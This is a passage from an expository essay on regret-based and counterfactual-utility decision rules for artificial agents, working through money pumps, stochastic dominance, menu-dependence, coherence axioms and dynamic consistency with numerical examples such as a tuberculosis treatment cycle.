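Suppose the agent holds X, and a trader offers Z in exchange for X and a fee of 0.4. After the fee, Z is better than X by 2.6 in state 1 and worse by 1.4 and 2.4 in the other two. The cubes of these differences add up to 17.6 − 2.7 − 13.8 ≈ 1, so the agent accepts. The trader then offers Y for Z and X for Y at the same fee. Each trade has the same three differences, so the agent accepts both. It now holds X again and has lost 1.2, whatever the state. It would have accepted any fee up to about 0.42 per trade.

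The agent pays almost as much even when the trades will probably make no difference to the yield. Suppose there is a 97 per cent chance that X, Y and Z all yield the same amount, and a 1 per cent chance of each state in the table. The agent still accepts a fee of 0.33 for each trade, because the cube of a small, certain loss is tiny compared with the cube of a large, improbable one. With an exponent of 1.5, the highest fee it accepts is just under 0.05.

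A minimax-regret agent is exploited by the same trades. Its largest regret is 2.6 if it keeps X and 2.4 if it takes Z less the fee. It trades at any fee below 0.5.

A harm penalty does not have this effect if the default is to keep what the agent already holds. Such an agent accepts only trades that raise its expected utility, so it cannot return to X with less money. Gelman and Mikhaeil's money-pump objection also fails in their own game of Russian roulette if the agent treats the gun it holds as the default. Switching from gun 0 to gun 1 still scores −1/21, and switching back scores 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12. The agent refuses both switches, so it cannot be money-pumped, although it may keep the deadlier gun.

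### Choosing a worse distribution

In the first trade, the agent accepts a loss of 0.4 to switch from Y to X, so it prefers X minus 0.4 to Y. Y offers equal chances of 0, 1 and 3, while the reduced X offers equal chances of −0.4, 0.6 and 2.6. Y stochastically dominates the reduced X, meaning Y gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of utility and a better chance of reaching some.

The agent never picks an action that is worse than another in every state, because Q is increasing. Here the reduced X is worse than Y in states 1 and 2 but much better in state 3, and the agent gives that one large difference too much weight. Over 1,000 independent repetitions, it would end up with about 400 units less than if it had taken Y each time. No trader is involved, so the agent can't avoid the loss by choosing carefully whom to trade with.

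Other rules in this family also lead agents to choose dominated prospects. A minimax-regret agent chooses the reduced X over Y because X's largest regret is 2.4 and Y's is 2.6, although the claim that Y dominates depends on knowing that the states are equally likely. The harm-averse agent also chose a dominated prospect when it picked the safe project over the bold one.

Robert's rule agrees with expected utility when there are only two actions, but it can disagree with it when there are three. Suppose one of the assassin's daggers is still worth 3, 12 and 12 and the other 3, 11 and 12, while the poison is now worth 12, 11.9 and 2.9. The poison scores about −0.07 on Robert's measure and the better dagger about −2.97, so an agent following the rule takes the poison. But the better dagger's possible results, from lowest to highest, are 3, 12 and 12, each at least as high as the corresponding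 result for the poison (2.9, 11.9 and 12).

### Changing the menu

Amartya Sen described what economists call the contraction condition. If an agent would choose an action from a large menu, it should still be willing to choose that action from any smaller menu that contains it.

An agent with a cycle of strict preferences between pairs must violate this condition. Suppose the agent takes X when all three actions are available. The condition then requires the agent to be willing to take X when only X and Z are available, but it takes Z. The same problem arises if it takes Y or Z from the three, because each action loses to one of the others. Changing how the agent scores three actions cannot fix this if its choices between two stay the same.

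The weak axiom of revealed preference, due to the economist Paul Samuelson, is stricter than the contraction condition. If an agent would take A from one menu that includes B, then whenever it would take B from a menu that includes A, it must also be willing to take A from that menu. Suppose an agent would take either A or B when those are the only options, but only A once C is added. This satisfies the contraction condition, because A is still acceptable on the smaller menu, but it violates the weak axiom, because the agent would take B with A available on the smaller menu, but takes only A on the larger one. If an agent may face any finite menu, the weak axiom is equivalent to the Arrow and Hurwicz condition described earlier. An agent then satisfies it exactly when it always takes whatever ranks highest in one complete, transitive ranking.

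Every rule that fails the contraction condition also fails the weak axiom.

| Rule | Cycles between pairs | Satisfies the contraction condition | Can take a stochastically dominated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, or least expected regret | No | Yes | No |
| Regret theory with a curved Q | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robert's comparative utility | No | No | Yes, with three or more actions |
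| Harm penalty with a fixed default | No | Yes | Yes |

The designer needs to run all three tests, because passing one doesn't guarantee passing the others. The harm penalty passes the menu test only if the default stays the same when the menu changes. If the default is "the most cautious action available", for example, adding a more cautious action can change how the agent ranks the other actions.

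Some failures of the contraction condition are easier to defend than others. The judge adds 0.4 to her loss from detaining someone for each milder option that would have worked, and she chooses supervision when release, supervision and detention are all available. If the law rules out release and she stops counting it as an option she could have used, the loss from supervision falls to 0.58 and the loss from detention falls to 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.48, so she detains. She has a reason for the change, since nobody can now complain that she should have released the person. The delivery robot had no comparable reason to stop checking its cupcakes when someone added an action it would never take, because the new action gave nobody grounds for complaint.

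### What transitivity costs

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove that a designer cannot keep a curved Q and remove the cycles by adjusting the rule if the agent still chooses by comparing two options with each other in each state. This holds for any continuous way of combining the regrets and rejoicings, such as averaging them or giving extra weight to the worst ones. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive, continuous and responsive to improvements in every state, they must be expected-utility preferences.

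In the table of X, Y and Z, comparing X with Y produces differences of −1, −2 and +3, each with a probability of one third. Comparing Y with Z, or Z with X, produces the same differences with the same probabilities. However the agent combines these differences, it must reach the same result in all three comparisons. If it prefers X to Y, it must also prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. Preferring Y to X creates a cycle in the opposite direction, so a transitive agent must be indifferent between all three.

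If the agent averages a function ψ(x, y), as in Fishburn's form of regret theory, the rest of the argument is short. Indifference requires the total to be zero for any three outcomes arranged in this way, which means that

ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

Let u(x) = ψ(x, 0), where 0 is some fixed outcome. Setting the middle outcome to 0 gives ψ(x, y) = ψ(x, 0) + ψ(0, y), which equals u(x) − u(y) because ψ(0, y) = −ψ(y, 0). The agent is then averaging plain differences in utility, which is the same as maximising expected utility.

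The argument for other ways of combining regrets starts from states where both options yield the same outcome. An agent feels no regret in such a state, so its preference cannot depend on what that outcome is. This property is close to the independence axiom, but it applies only when the shared part occurs in the same states under both options. If the agent's preferences are also transitive, it is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities but in different states, and so it satisfies the independence axiom.

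The original proof needed a correction because its step from equal distributions to indifference fails for an agent that may leave options unranked, as Chang and Liu (2024) pointed out in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*. An agent that ranks no pair, even as equal, has no preference cycles, but it also isn't indifferent between options with equal distributions. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal stated the missing assumptions, including completeness. They acknowledge that their continuity assumption there directly implies the disputed step, which might make the proof seem circular. But Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, show that the step also holds under a weaker assumption. The theorem still holds with the added assumptions, but it need not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

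*Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the axioms. If an agent's choices are to depend on how the outcomes of its options are correlated, transitivity is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that must be dropped. This also affects salience theory, which is discussed in *Axiomatic Salience* (Lanzani, 2019). Salience theory explains some of the choices in Allais's problems by the extra attention people pay to states where the payoffs differ greatly.

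Regret theory keeps part of transitivity. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) notes that the theory's axioms replace transitivity with d-transitivity, which requires consistency only when, in one of the comparisons, one action is at least as good as the other in every state. For example, if the agent prefers Y to Z, it must also prefer any improved version of Y to Z.

Treating the options as independent draws is one way to avoid the theorem. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret preferences over independent lotteries are transitive if Q(d) is proportional to aᵈ − a⁻ᵈ for some a greater than 1, and that no other curved Q makes them transitive. With this Q, preferences are transitive because each lottery gets its own score, the average of aᵘ divided by the average of a⁻ᵘ, where u is the utility of the outcome. This Q is convex for gains, so it can still explain Allais's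 choices, and it respects stochastic dominance for independent lotteries.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, consider an agent that compares each outcome with the whole lottery it turned down. Their example is a gambler who loses at roulette and regrets not having played craps, without comparing his loss with any particular roll of the dice. Such an agent can have transitive preferences without maximising expected utility. If its preferences are transitive, it can compare each outcome with the certain payment it considers as good as the lottery it turned down, instead of with the lottery itself.

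Both approaches depend only on the options' separate distributions, so they can't help a designer who cares about the joint distribution. An agent that treats X, Y and Z as independent is indifferent between them, but it ignores what the other actions would have yielded in each state.

A fixed default also avoids cycles, because the agent compares each option with the default instead of with the other options. If X is the default and harm has a weight of 1, X scores 1.33 and Y and Z each score 0.33. This ranking is transitive and reflects the joint distribution. However, the agent still treats three identical prospects differently, which is why it can choose a dominated one. Koch and colleagues instead avoid cycles by redefining what the agent has preferences about.

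### Whether a cycle leads to losses

An agent with cyclic preferences doesn't have to lose money. Suppose it knows that all three of the trader's offers are coming and works backwards. If it held Y at the last offer, it would accept X, so taking Y at the second offer means ending up with X. It prefers Z to X, so it stops at Z. It has paid one fee, and it prefers Z less 0.4 to the X it started with.

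A different series of offers can exploit an agent with this kind of foresight. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such a series to defend transitivity. The agent again holds X.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays 0.4, keeps X and gets no more offers | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It swaps X for Y and gets no more offers | It gets offer 3 |
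| 3 | It swaps X for Z | It keeps X |

At offer 3, the agent would take Z. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. At offer 1, it is choosing between Y and X less 0.4, and it prefers X less 0.4. It therefore pays 0.4 to keep X, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that such arguments show that agents must maximise expected utility or else follow strategies that are certain to leave them worse off. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not imply that an agent that violates its axioms will lose anything. Thornley focuses mainly on incomplete preferences, and he suggests that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.

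The same policy works against Gustafsson's offers. An agent that has turned down Y will not take Z at offer 3, because it prefers Y to Z, so it keeps X. It can foresee this at offer 2, so it refuses Y there because it prefers X to Y. It then has no reason to pay at offer 1. The drawback is that its choice between X and Z now depends on what it turned down earlier. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational agent considers only what it can still get. Anyone who rejects this assumption can accept cyclic preferences without accepting that they lead to certain losses.

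The agent can also treat the whole series of offers as a single menu. In the trader's original scheme, it can end up with X, Z less 0.4, Y less 0.8, or X less 1.2. Suppose it compares each of these with the best of the four in each state and averages the cubes of the shortfalls. X has the smallest average, 6.4, and the highest expected utility, so the agent refuses every trade. This works only if the agent knows all the offers in advance and sticks to its decision when each one arrives.

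Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, argues for transitivity without relying on a trader who exploits preference cycles. A consequence is predictably regrettable, in his sense, if it results from a mistake the agent could have recognised beforehand, and not just from bad luck. He repeats Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid all such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom. Avoiding them in every tree is a demanding standard, because it includes trees the agent will never face.

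Hammond also discusses a more permissive standard from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. A designer could apply this standard by showing the table of X, Y and Z to the people the agent works for. Most would probably not want to pay 0.4 to swap one of these lotteries for another, but some might if they expected to see all three results.

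How much a preference cycle matters depends on what the agent does. An agent that trades with strangers is at risk of exploitation, particularly if they can test it repeatedly and work out its Q. A hospital's agent is unlikely to meet anyone who exploits a cycle by selling it one treatment after another, but when three treatments form a cycle, the rule does not determine which one to give. Designers should worry first about stochastic dominance failures, which waste money or harm health in either setting, even if the agent never makes more than one choice at a time.

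### Choosing by lot

When no action beats all the others, the agent can choose at random. Fishburn and others proposed setting the probabilities so that no other action or mixture of actions beats the chosen mixture, which economists call a maximal lottery. For any two actions, averaging Q over the states gives an amount that one gains and the other loses, as in a two-player zero-sum game where both players have the same moves. Von Neumann's theorem on such games guarantees that an unbeatable mixture exists for any finite menu.

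The cycle of X, Y and Z is like rock, paper, scissors. Each action beats one of the others by 6 and loses to the other by 6, so the maximal lottery picks each with probability one third. Against X, for example, this lottery gains 6 when it picks Z, loses 6 when it picks Y and ties when it picks X, averaging zero.

Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of the contraction condition. If a maximal lottery gives no weight to an action, removing that action from the menu can't make the lottery beatable. But adding an option can still change how the agent chooses among the existing ones. With only X and Y available, the agent always takes X, but when Z is added, it takes Y a third of the time.

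Randomising does not deal with dominated actions either. If X is worth 0.4 less in every state, it is certain to be the worst of the three on average, yet the maximal lottery still gives it a probability of one third. Y gets about 65 per cent and Z about 2 per cent. Almost all of Z's share has moved to Y because Y now loses to X by very little.

The agent must also abide by the draw. If the lottery selects X and a trader then offers Z for a fee of 0.4, the agent will want to accept, and the cycle of trades can start again. A maximal lottery is therefore useful for an agent that makes one choice and cannot reverse it. If the agent can trade afterwards, it also needs a policy for refusing offers. Even then, a doctor may find it hard to explain to a patient why a random draw decided her treatment when the rule ranks another treatment above it.

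## The axioms under which such an agent is coherent

An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X appears to violate transitivity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Whether it does depends on what an outcome includes. The axioms apply to lotteries over outcomes but don't specify this. Critics of counterfactual utilities include only what the agent receives, while defenders also include what every other action would have yielded.

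### Two lotteries with the same prizes

Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate the charge of incoherence with two lotteries. Lottery A pays $100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Lottery B starts with a coin toss. Heads pays $100, and tails gives the agent a ticket in another lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.2. B's overall chance of paying is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as A's.

Suppose the agent values $100 at 1 and $0 at 0, but takes 10 per cent off the value of any lottery because it dislikes uncertainty. Lottery A gives a 60 per cent chance of $100, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Lottery B gives a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of a ticket, which in turn has a 20 per cent chance of winning $100. The ticket is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so B is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.531. The agent prefers A because it discounts the ticket in B and then discounts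 B as a whole. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, a lottery is a list of prizes and their probabilities. A and B both give a 60 per cent chance of $100, so they are the same lottery, and an agent that satisfies the axioms cannot prefer one to the other.

This agent never compares its lottery with one it turned down, so the example doesn't involve regret or harm. But the same objection applies to agents that do make such comparisons. The regret-theory agent strictly prefers X to Y, although each offers equal chances of 0, 1 and 3. If an outcome includes only what the agent receives, this preference alone conflicts with the framework, whether or not it leads to a cycle.

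Gelman and Mikhaeil add that when a rule is incoherent, it should be possible to construct a money pump or another case where following the rule leads to a bad decision. Their example, Russian roulette, is not a money pump. They say such a rule may still be appropriate in some settings, so their conclusion is milder than the word "incoherent" suggests.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud argue that avoiding harm can lead to a cycle. They add weak antibiotics to their hypothetical choice between strong antibiotics and no treatment. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

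| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), 1/6 of patients | Latent infection (4), 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant disease (2), 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Disease resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

A doctor switches to a new treatment if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest, so she adopts them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones benefit the half of patients who would develop extensively resistant disease on the strong ones. They also benefit any patients they cure completely whom the strong ones would have cured with side effects, which is at most another 1/6, so she switches again. After these two switches, between 2/3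 and 5/6 of patients are worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

The problem does not depend on the joint distribution. Sawant and Stensrud mention one exception, where the outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated and the first two comparisons are ties. Even then, no complete and transitive ranking fits the doctor's preferences, because the doctor is indifferent between none and strong and between strong and weak, yet prefers none to weak.

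The cycle arises because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sparing a sixth of patients some side effects counts as much as saving a sixth from death. A harm penalty based on the size of the loss, like the one Richens and colleagues use, cannot produce this cycle, because it recommends a switch only if the switch raises expected utility. The doctor could also avoid the cycle by always comparing with no treatment. She would then rank strong antibiotics at least as high as no treatment, and weak antibiotics last. The cycle therefore requires both counting patients and changing the default after each trial. Sawant and Stensrud say they carefully constructed the example to show the problem, but hospitals revise their standard of care after trials too.

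### Putting the forgone outcomes into the outcome

Koch and colleagues reply by changing what the agent's preferences are about. In the drug example, an outcome might be "the patient got the drug and lived, and would have died without it", rather than just "the patient lived". Two actions and four kinds of patient give eight such outcomes. The agent has preferences between prospects, each of which assigns a probability to each of the eight outcomes.

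In their main theorem, Koch and colleagues prove that preferences between these prospects satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some counterfactual utility represents them. The utility is unique except for its zero point and unit. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a longer list of outcomes. The proof requires only a joint distribution, so the result holds whether each patient's response is fixed in advance or partly random.

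The axioms still exclude some decision rules on this larger domain. Continuity excludes an absolute ban on causing deaths, because for a doctor who follows such a ban, no chance of causing a death is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. Independence requires that a doctor who would give the drug in each of two populations also give it in a mixture of them.

Koch and colleagues show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, averaging each patient's outcomes before comparing them, can violate independence. In the version they attribute to Gelman and Mikhaeil, a treatment scores 0.5 if it has the higher survival rate and zero otherwise. Suppose everyone in one population lives only if treated, and everyone in a second lives only if untreated. Treating scores 0.5 in the first population and zero in the second. If 40 per cent of a mixed population comes from the first and 60 per cent from the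 second, the treatment has the lower survival rate, so treating scores zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between treating the mixed population and treating the second, although independence requires it to prefer treating the mixed one.

### Two axioms that lead to simpler utilities

Koch and colleagues add an axiom they call irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Suppose an agent takes the same action in two populations of patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that action's outcomes have the same distribution in both. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two prospects, whatever the other actions would have yielded.

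Under this axiom, giving the drug to an always survivor must be as good as giving it to a responder, because both live. Giving it to a harmed patient must be as good as giving it to a never survivor, because both die. The utility can therefore depend only on the action and its own outcome. Koch and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four if and only if a standard utility represents them.

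A weaker axiom, irrelevance of counterfactual correlation, allows the agent to care about forgone outcomes but not about how they are correlated. It requires indifference only if every action's outcomes have the same separate distribution in both populations. A population of half always survivors and half never survivors looks the same in a trial as one of half responders and half harmed, so giving the drug must be equally good in both. If each pair shows the result with the drug and then without it, this means

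u(live, live) + u(die, die) = u(live, die) + u(die, live)

Rearranging gives

u(live, live) − u(live, die) = u(die, live) − u(die, die)

The patient's outcome without the drug therefore changes the score by the same amount whether or not the patient survives with the drug. This makes the utility a sum of terms, one for each action's outcome. Koch and colleagues prove that this condition and the original four axioms together give exactly these additive utilities. A trial can identify their expected values.

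The doctor who gives each death caused the same weight as two lives saved violates both extra axioms. She scores the drug 0 for the always survivors, 1 for the responders, −2 for the harmed and 0 for the never survivors. The left side of the rearranged equation is −1 and the right side is −2. She can still satisfy the original four axioms, but she needs to know the joint distribution.

### Three lotteries that beat each other

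Koch and colleagues use three lotteries to show how a cycle can disappear on the larger domain. Lottery a pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery b pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery c pays 3, 5 or 7. Within each lottery the three payoffs are equally likely, and they average 5. The draws are independent. When choosing between two lotteries, the agent scores 1 if its lottery pays more than the other and 0 otherwise.

Lottery a beats b in five of the nine equally likely combinations of payments. Its payment of 9 beats all three of b's payments, and its 2 and 4 each beat only b's 1. Lottery b also beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. The agent therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

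On the larger domain, each prospect also includes the lottery the agent turned down, so the three choices involve six prospects.

| Choice | Preferred prospect | Score | Rejected prospect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a, with b forgone | 5/9 | b, with a forgone | 4/9 |
| b or c | b, with c forgone | 5/9 | c, with b forgone | 4/9 |
| c or a | c, with a forgone | 5/9 | a, with c forgone | 4/9 |

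The preferences would form a cycle only if the b that loses to a were the same prospect as the b that beats c. On this domain, they are different prospects with different scores. The three preferred prospects tie for first and the three rejected ones tie for last, so the ranking is transitive. Koch and colleagues give the same reply to Sawant and Stensrud, noting that "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are different prospects.

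### Two ways back to what the agent receives

A designer usually wants to know how the agent ranks a, b and c themselves. Koch and colleagues describe two ways to derive such a ranking, which they call projections.

In the menu-dependent projection, the agent compares each action only with the others currently available, as in regret theory, and this brings back the cycle between a, b and c. If the agent uses the same utility for every pair, the transitive-regret theorem applies, so the agent is sure to avoid cycles only if it chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would.

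The context-dependent projection uses a fixed list of actions and one joint distribution for all of them. The agent calculates each action's score from the whole list and keeps that score even when some actions are unavailable. The agent's ranking is therefore transitive, and making an action unavailable cannot change how the agent ranks the others.

| Requirement on choices between the actions themselves | Menu-dependent | Context-dependent |
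|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Not always | Yes |
| Contraction condition | Not always | Yes |
| Independence | Not always | Not always |

Koch and colleagues think the context-dependent projection is natural for the tuberculosis example, since the doctor has to choose one of three options. Suppose a patient's results under the options are independent, and each option's score is the expected number of rivals it beats. Giving no treatment scores about 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the doctor gives no treatment. If weak antibiotics become unavailable but still count as a rival in the scoring, she still gives no treatment, even though 58 per cent of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated. Under the menu-dependent projection, she would switch to strong antibiotics.

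The rule for two treatments also doesn't determine the rule for three. If each treatment's score is instead its chance of giving the best result of the three, strong antibiotics come first with 42 per cent, ahead of no treatment with 35 per cent. Both scoring methods agree with the original rule when there are only two treatments, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

Another of Koch and colleagues' examples shows that an unavailable action can change the agent's choice. Action a yields 1 for certain, and action b yields 1 or 0 with equal probability. Action c is listed but unavailable. The agent scores a as 1 minus c's outcome, and b as b's own outcome. If c has a 25 per cent chance of yielding 1, a scores 0.75 and b scores 0.5, so the agent takes a. If c's chance is 75 per cent, a scores 0.25 and the agent takes b.

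The second choice is bad if more is better, because b never yields more than a and yields less half the time. Yet the utility is additive and satisfies all four axioms on the larger domain. Koch and colleagues use this utility to show that the ranking depends on context, without recommending it. The example also shows that an agent can satisfy the axioms and still choose a dominated action.

In the same setup, the agent violates independence when c has a 25 per cent chance of yielding 1. If c scores 0.625, the agent ranks a first, c second and b last. But b gives the same chances as a lottery that yields a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. Since the agent prefers a to c, independence requires it to prefer this mixture to c. Koch and colleagues note that context-dependent rankings can also violate continuity.

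### Whether finer descriptions make transitivity empty

The philosopher John Broome defended transitivity in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that if the choice someone faces affects how good an option is for them, a full description of the option should include that effect. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 may be a different outcome from winning nothing after turning down another gamble.

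This defence may leave transitivity ruling nothing out. If every change in the alternatives creates a new outcome, one can redescribe any apparent cycle as preferences between different things. With the three lotteries, an agent that chooses one from each pair can show eight patterns, two of them cycles. For each pattern, there is a utility on Koch and colleagues' domain that satisfies all four axioms and produces it. Observing these choices could therefore never show that the agent was incoherent.

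Independence also constrains choices much less on the larger domain. In Kahneman and Tversky's choices, the second pair of lotteries offers the first pair's prizes with a quarter of the probability, and nothing otherwise. If outcomes are only payments, the added chance of nothing is common to both lotteries and should not affect the choice. On the larger domain, each outcome includes the action taken, so receiving nothing from one lottery is a different outcome from receiving nothing from the other. Independence does not apply because the lotteries no longer have a common part.

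The axioms exclude absolute bans and some rules that average outcomes before comparing them. They also require the agent to treat identical comparisons identically. Each pairwise comparison among X, Y and Z involves the same joint distribution with the names changed. If the names don't matter to the agent and it prefers X to Y, the axioms on the larger domain therefore require it to prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which is the cycle that critics regard as irrational.

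One answer to the problem is to limit which differences can justify a preference. Broome made this limit part of his argument against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. Koch and colleagues similarly hold that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility or set of outcomes to use.

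That is a reasonable division of labour for a statistician advising a hospital, but someone who designs an agent has to write its utility function. The designer can defend treating a death the agent causes differently from one it fails to prevent by pointing to the patient who would otherwise have lived. It is harder to defend an agent that values a lottery for beating another when nobody else holds the other lottery and nobody will feel regret. Schwarz would keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, regard this as "utterly unpractical" for regret, and says they may be right.

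Gelman responded to Koch and colleagues on his blog in May 2026. He hoped their paper would help clear up the issues, but wrote that he did not see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and had never thought regret made sense as a concept in decision theory. He was objecting to what the agent cares about, so proving that the agent is consistent cannot resolve his objection.

### Preferences that no choice reveals

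On the larger domain, completeness requires the agent to compare prospects from different situations. It must rank "a, with b forgone" against "b, with c forgone". It must also rank giving the drug in population 1 against giving it in population 2, a choice a doctor never makes because she doesn't decide which population her patients come from.

Agents that always act alike can differ in such preferences. An agent that minimises expected regret makes the same choice in every population as an expected-utility agent that counts only survivors, and both give the drug in populations 1 and 2. But the first agent's expected regret from giving the drug is zero in population 1 and 0.3 in population 2, where the drug kills 30 of 100 patients who would otherwise have lived. It therefore prefers giving the drug in population 1 to giving it in population 2, while the expected-utility agent is indifferent.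 Only the expected-utility agent satisfies irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes.

Koch and colleagues answer that people sometimes do choose between populations. An official with enough money to introduce a policy in only one of two cities has to compare its effects in both. Koch and colleagues also need these comparisons to determine the utility. Without the comparisons, one could not tell whether a kind of patient strongly influences the agent's choices because the agent thinks that kind is common or because the agent cares more about that kind.

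The example of the two cities is only a partial answer to the objection. If the official chooses one city, the outcome the policy would have had in the other is forgone, and a full description of the prospect should include it. She is then comparing prospects that differ from those the axiom requires her to rank. The same happens if someone offers an agent a choice between "a, with b forgone" and "b, with c forgone", because taking b would also mean forgoing a.

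A better reply is that people can judge situations they could never choose between. Many would say it is worse to give a drug that saves 40 people and kills 30 than to give one that saves 10 and kills nobody. A designer can ask people for such judgements, although no observed choice will confirm them.

Koch and colleagues also prove a more modest theorem that holds the population fixed and requires only preferences between policies, including policies that no doctor can follow, such as giving the drug only to responders. Even when the population's probabilities are known, the theorem determines the utility only up to an added amount that depends on the patient's kind. They consider this a serious drawback because they want to compare scores between kinds of patient. It matters less to a designer who only needs the agent to choose an action, because the added amount is the same for every action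 and cancels when actions are compared.

### What happens when the agent trades

An agent can satisfy the axioms on the larger domain and still lose money. Suppose the agent holds lottery b, and a trader offers a in exchange for b and a fee of 0.9. Every payment in a differs from every payment in b by at least 1, so a still beats b with probability 5/9 after the fee. The agent accepts, then trades a for c and c for b, paying the same fee each time. It now holds b again and has lost 2.7 for certain, more than half of what b pays on average.

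At each trade, the agent maximises expected counterfactual utility and satisfies all four axioms. Its score even ends higher than it started. Keeping *b* at the start scored 4/9, when the alternative was *a* minus the fee. At the end, *b* minus 2.7 scores 5/9, because the agent compares it with *c* minus 1.8. The person it works for nevertheless has 2.7 less to spend whatever the lotteries pay, though a defender could say that the agent has not returned to the same prospect.

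As with X, Y and Z, the agent does better if it treats the whole series of offers as one menu. It can end up with b, a minus 0.9, c minus 1.8 or b minus 2.7. If each result is scored by the expected number of other results it beats, the scores are about 2.1, 1.6, 1.3 and 1, so the agent keeps b and pays nothing.

Koch and colleagues are right that caring about forgone outcomes does not by itself violate the axioms, and that a designer who wants to avoid causing deaths can state that aim consistently. But their critics are also right that people receive money and health, not descriptions of prospects, and that an agent can be consistent on the larger domain while giving up money and health for nothing.

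### What a designer has to assume

To claim that an agent satisfies the axioms on the larger domain, a designer must make several assumptions.

- Every combination of outcomes has a probability, even if no experiment can reveal it. To calculate its scores, the agent also needs an estimate of the joint distribution, unless its utility is additive.
- The descriptions include every forgone outcome that the utility counts, and the designer has specified whether unavailable actions belong in the comparison.
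- One utility function applies across all the prospects that the designer wants the agent to rank, including those from larger menus.
- The agent can rank any two of these prospects, including ones that it could never choose between.
- The agent will accept a small enough chance of any harm in return for a sufficient benefit.

The designer also has to justify the differences that the utility counts, since the axioms do not distinguish a patient's complaint from an arbitrary wish to beat another lottery. If the agent will trade, the designer must rule out guaranteed losses by also assuming that a result that is worse in every state scores lower, that the agent knows all the offers before it accepts any, and that it still follows its original choice when the later offers arrive.

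## Keeping to a plan over several steps

A series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each choice seems right when the agent makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes this as a dynamic choice problem. Agents that judge actions by their alternatives are especially prone to it, because each step can remove one of those alternatives. An agent can avoid a series of trades that leaves it worse off by treating all the offers as one menu, but only if it still follows its plan when the later offers arrive.

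### When an option lapses

Suppose an agent faces the three-action table in two steps. It first decides whether to take C. If it declines, C is no longer available, and it chooses between A and B without having learned anything more about the state. A yields 6 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, B yields 3 and 4, and C yields 0 and 7.

At the start, a minimax-regret agent plans to let C lapse and then take B. If the agent still compares A and B with C at the second step, it keeps to this plan. If it drops C from the comparison, it switches to A, which it also chooses when only A and B are available. The agent has learned nothing new and the outcomes of A and B haven't changed, so it switches only because it carried out the first half of its own plan.

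Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, separates reversals caused by changes in the available options from those caused by new information. To test an agent for dynamic consistency, a designer asks at each step which complete plan it would choose if it could commit itself from then on, and checks that the answers agree. The commitment has to be hypothetical, because an agent that really committed itself at the first step would have no later choices to compare. Hayashi proves that an agent that considers only what it can still do will pass this test in every problem only if its choice between two options never depends on which others are available. Minimax regret choices do depend on this, so such an agent using minimax regret will fail the test in some problems.

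In one of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell a share now, after one period or after two. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose in the first, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell. The plan with the smallest maximum regret is to sell after the first period if the price has fallen and after the second if it rose in the first.

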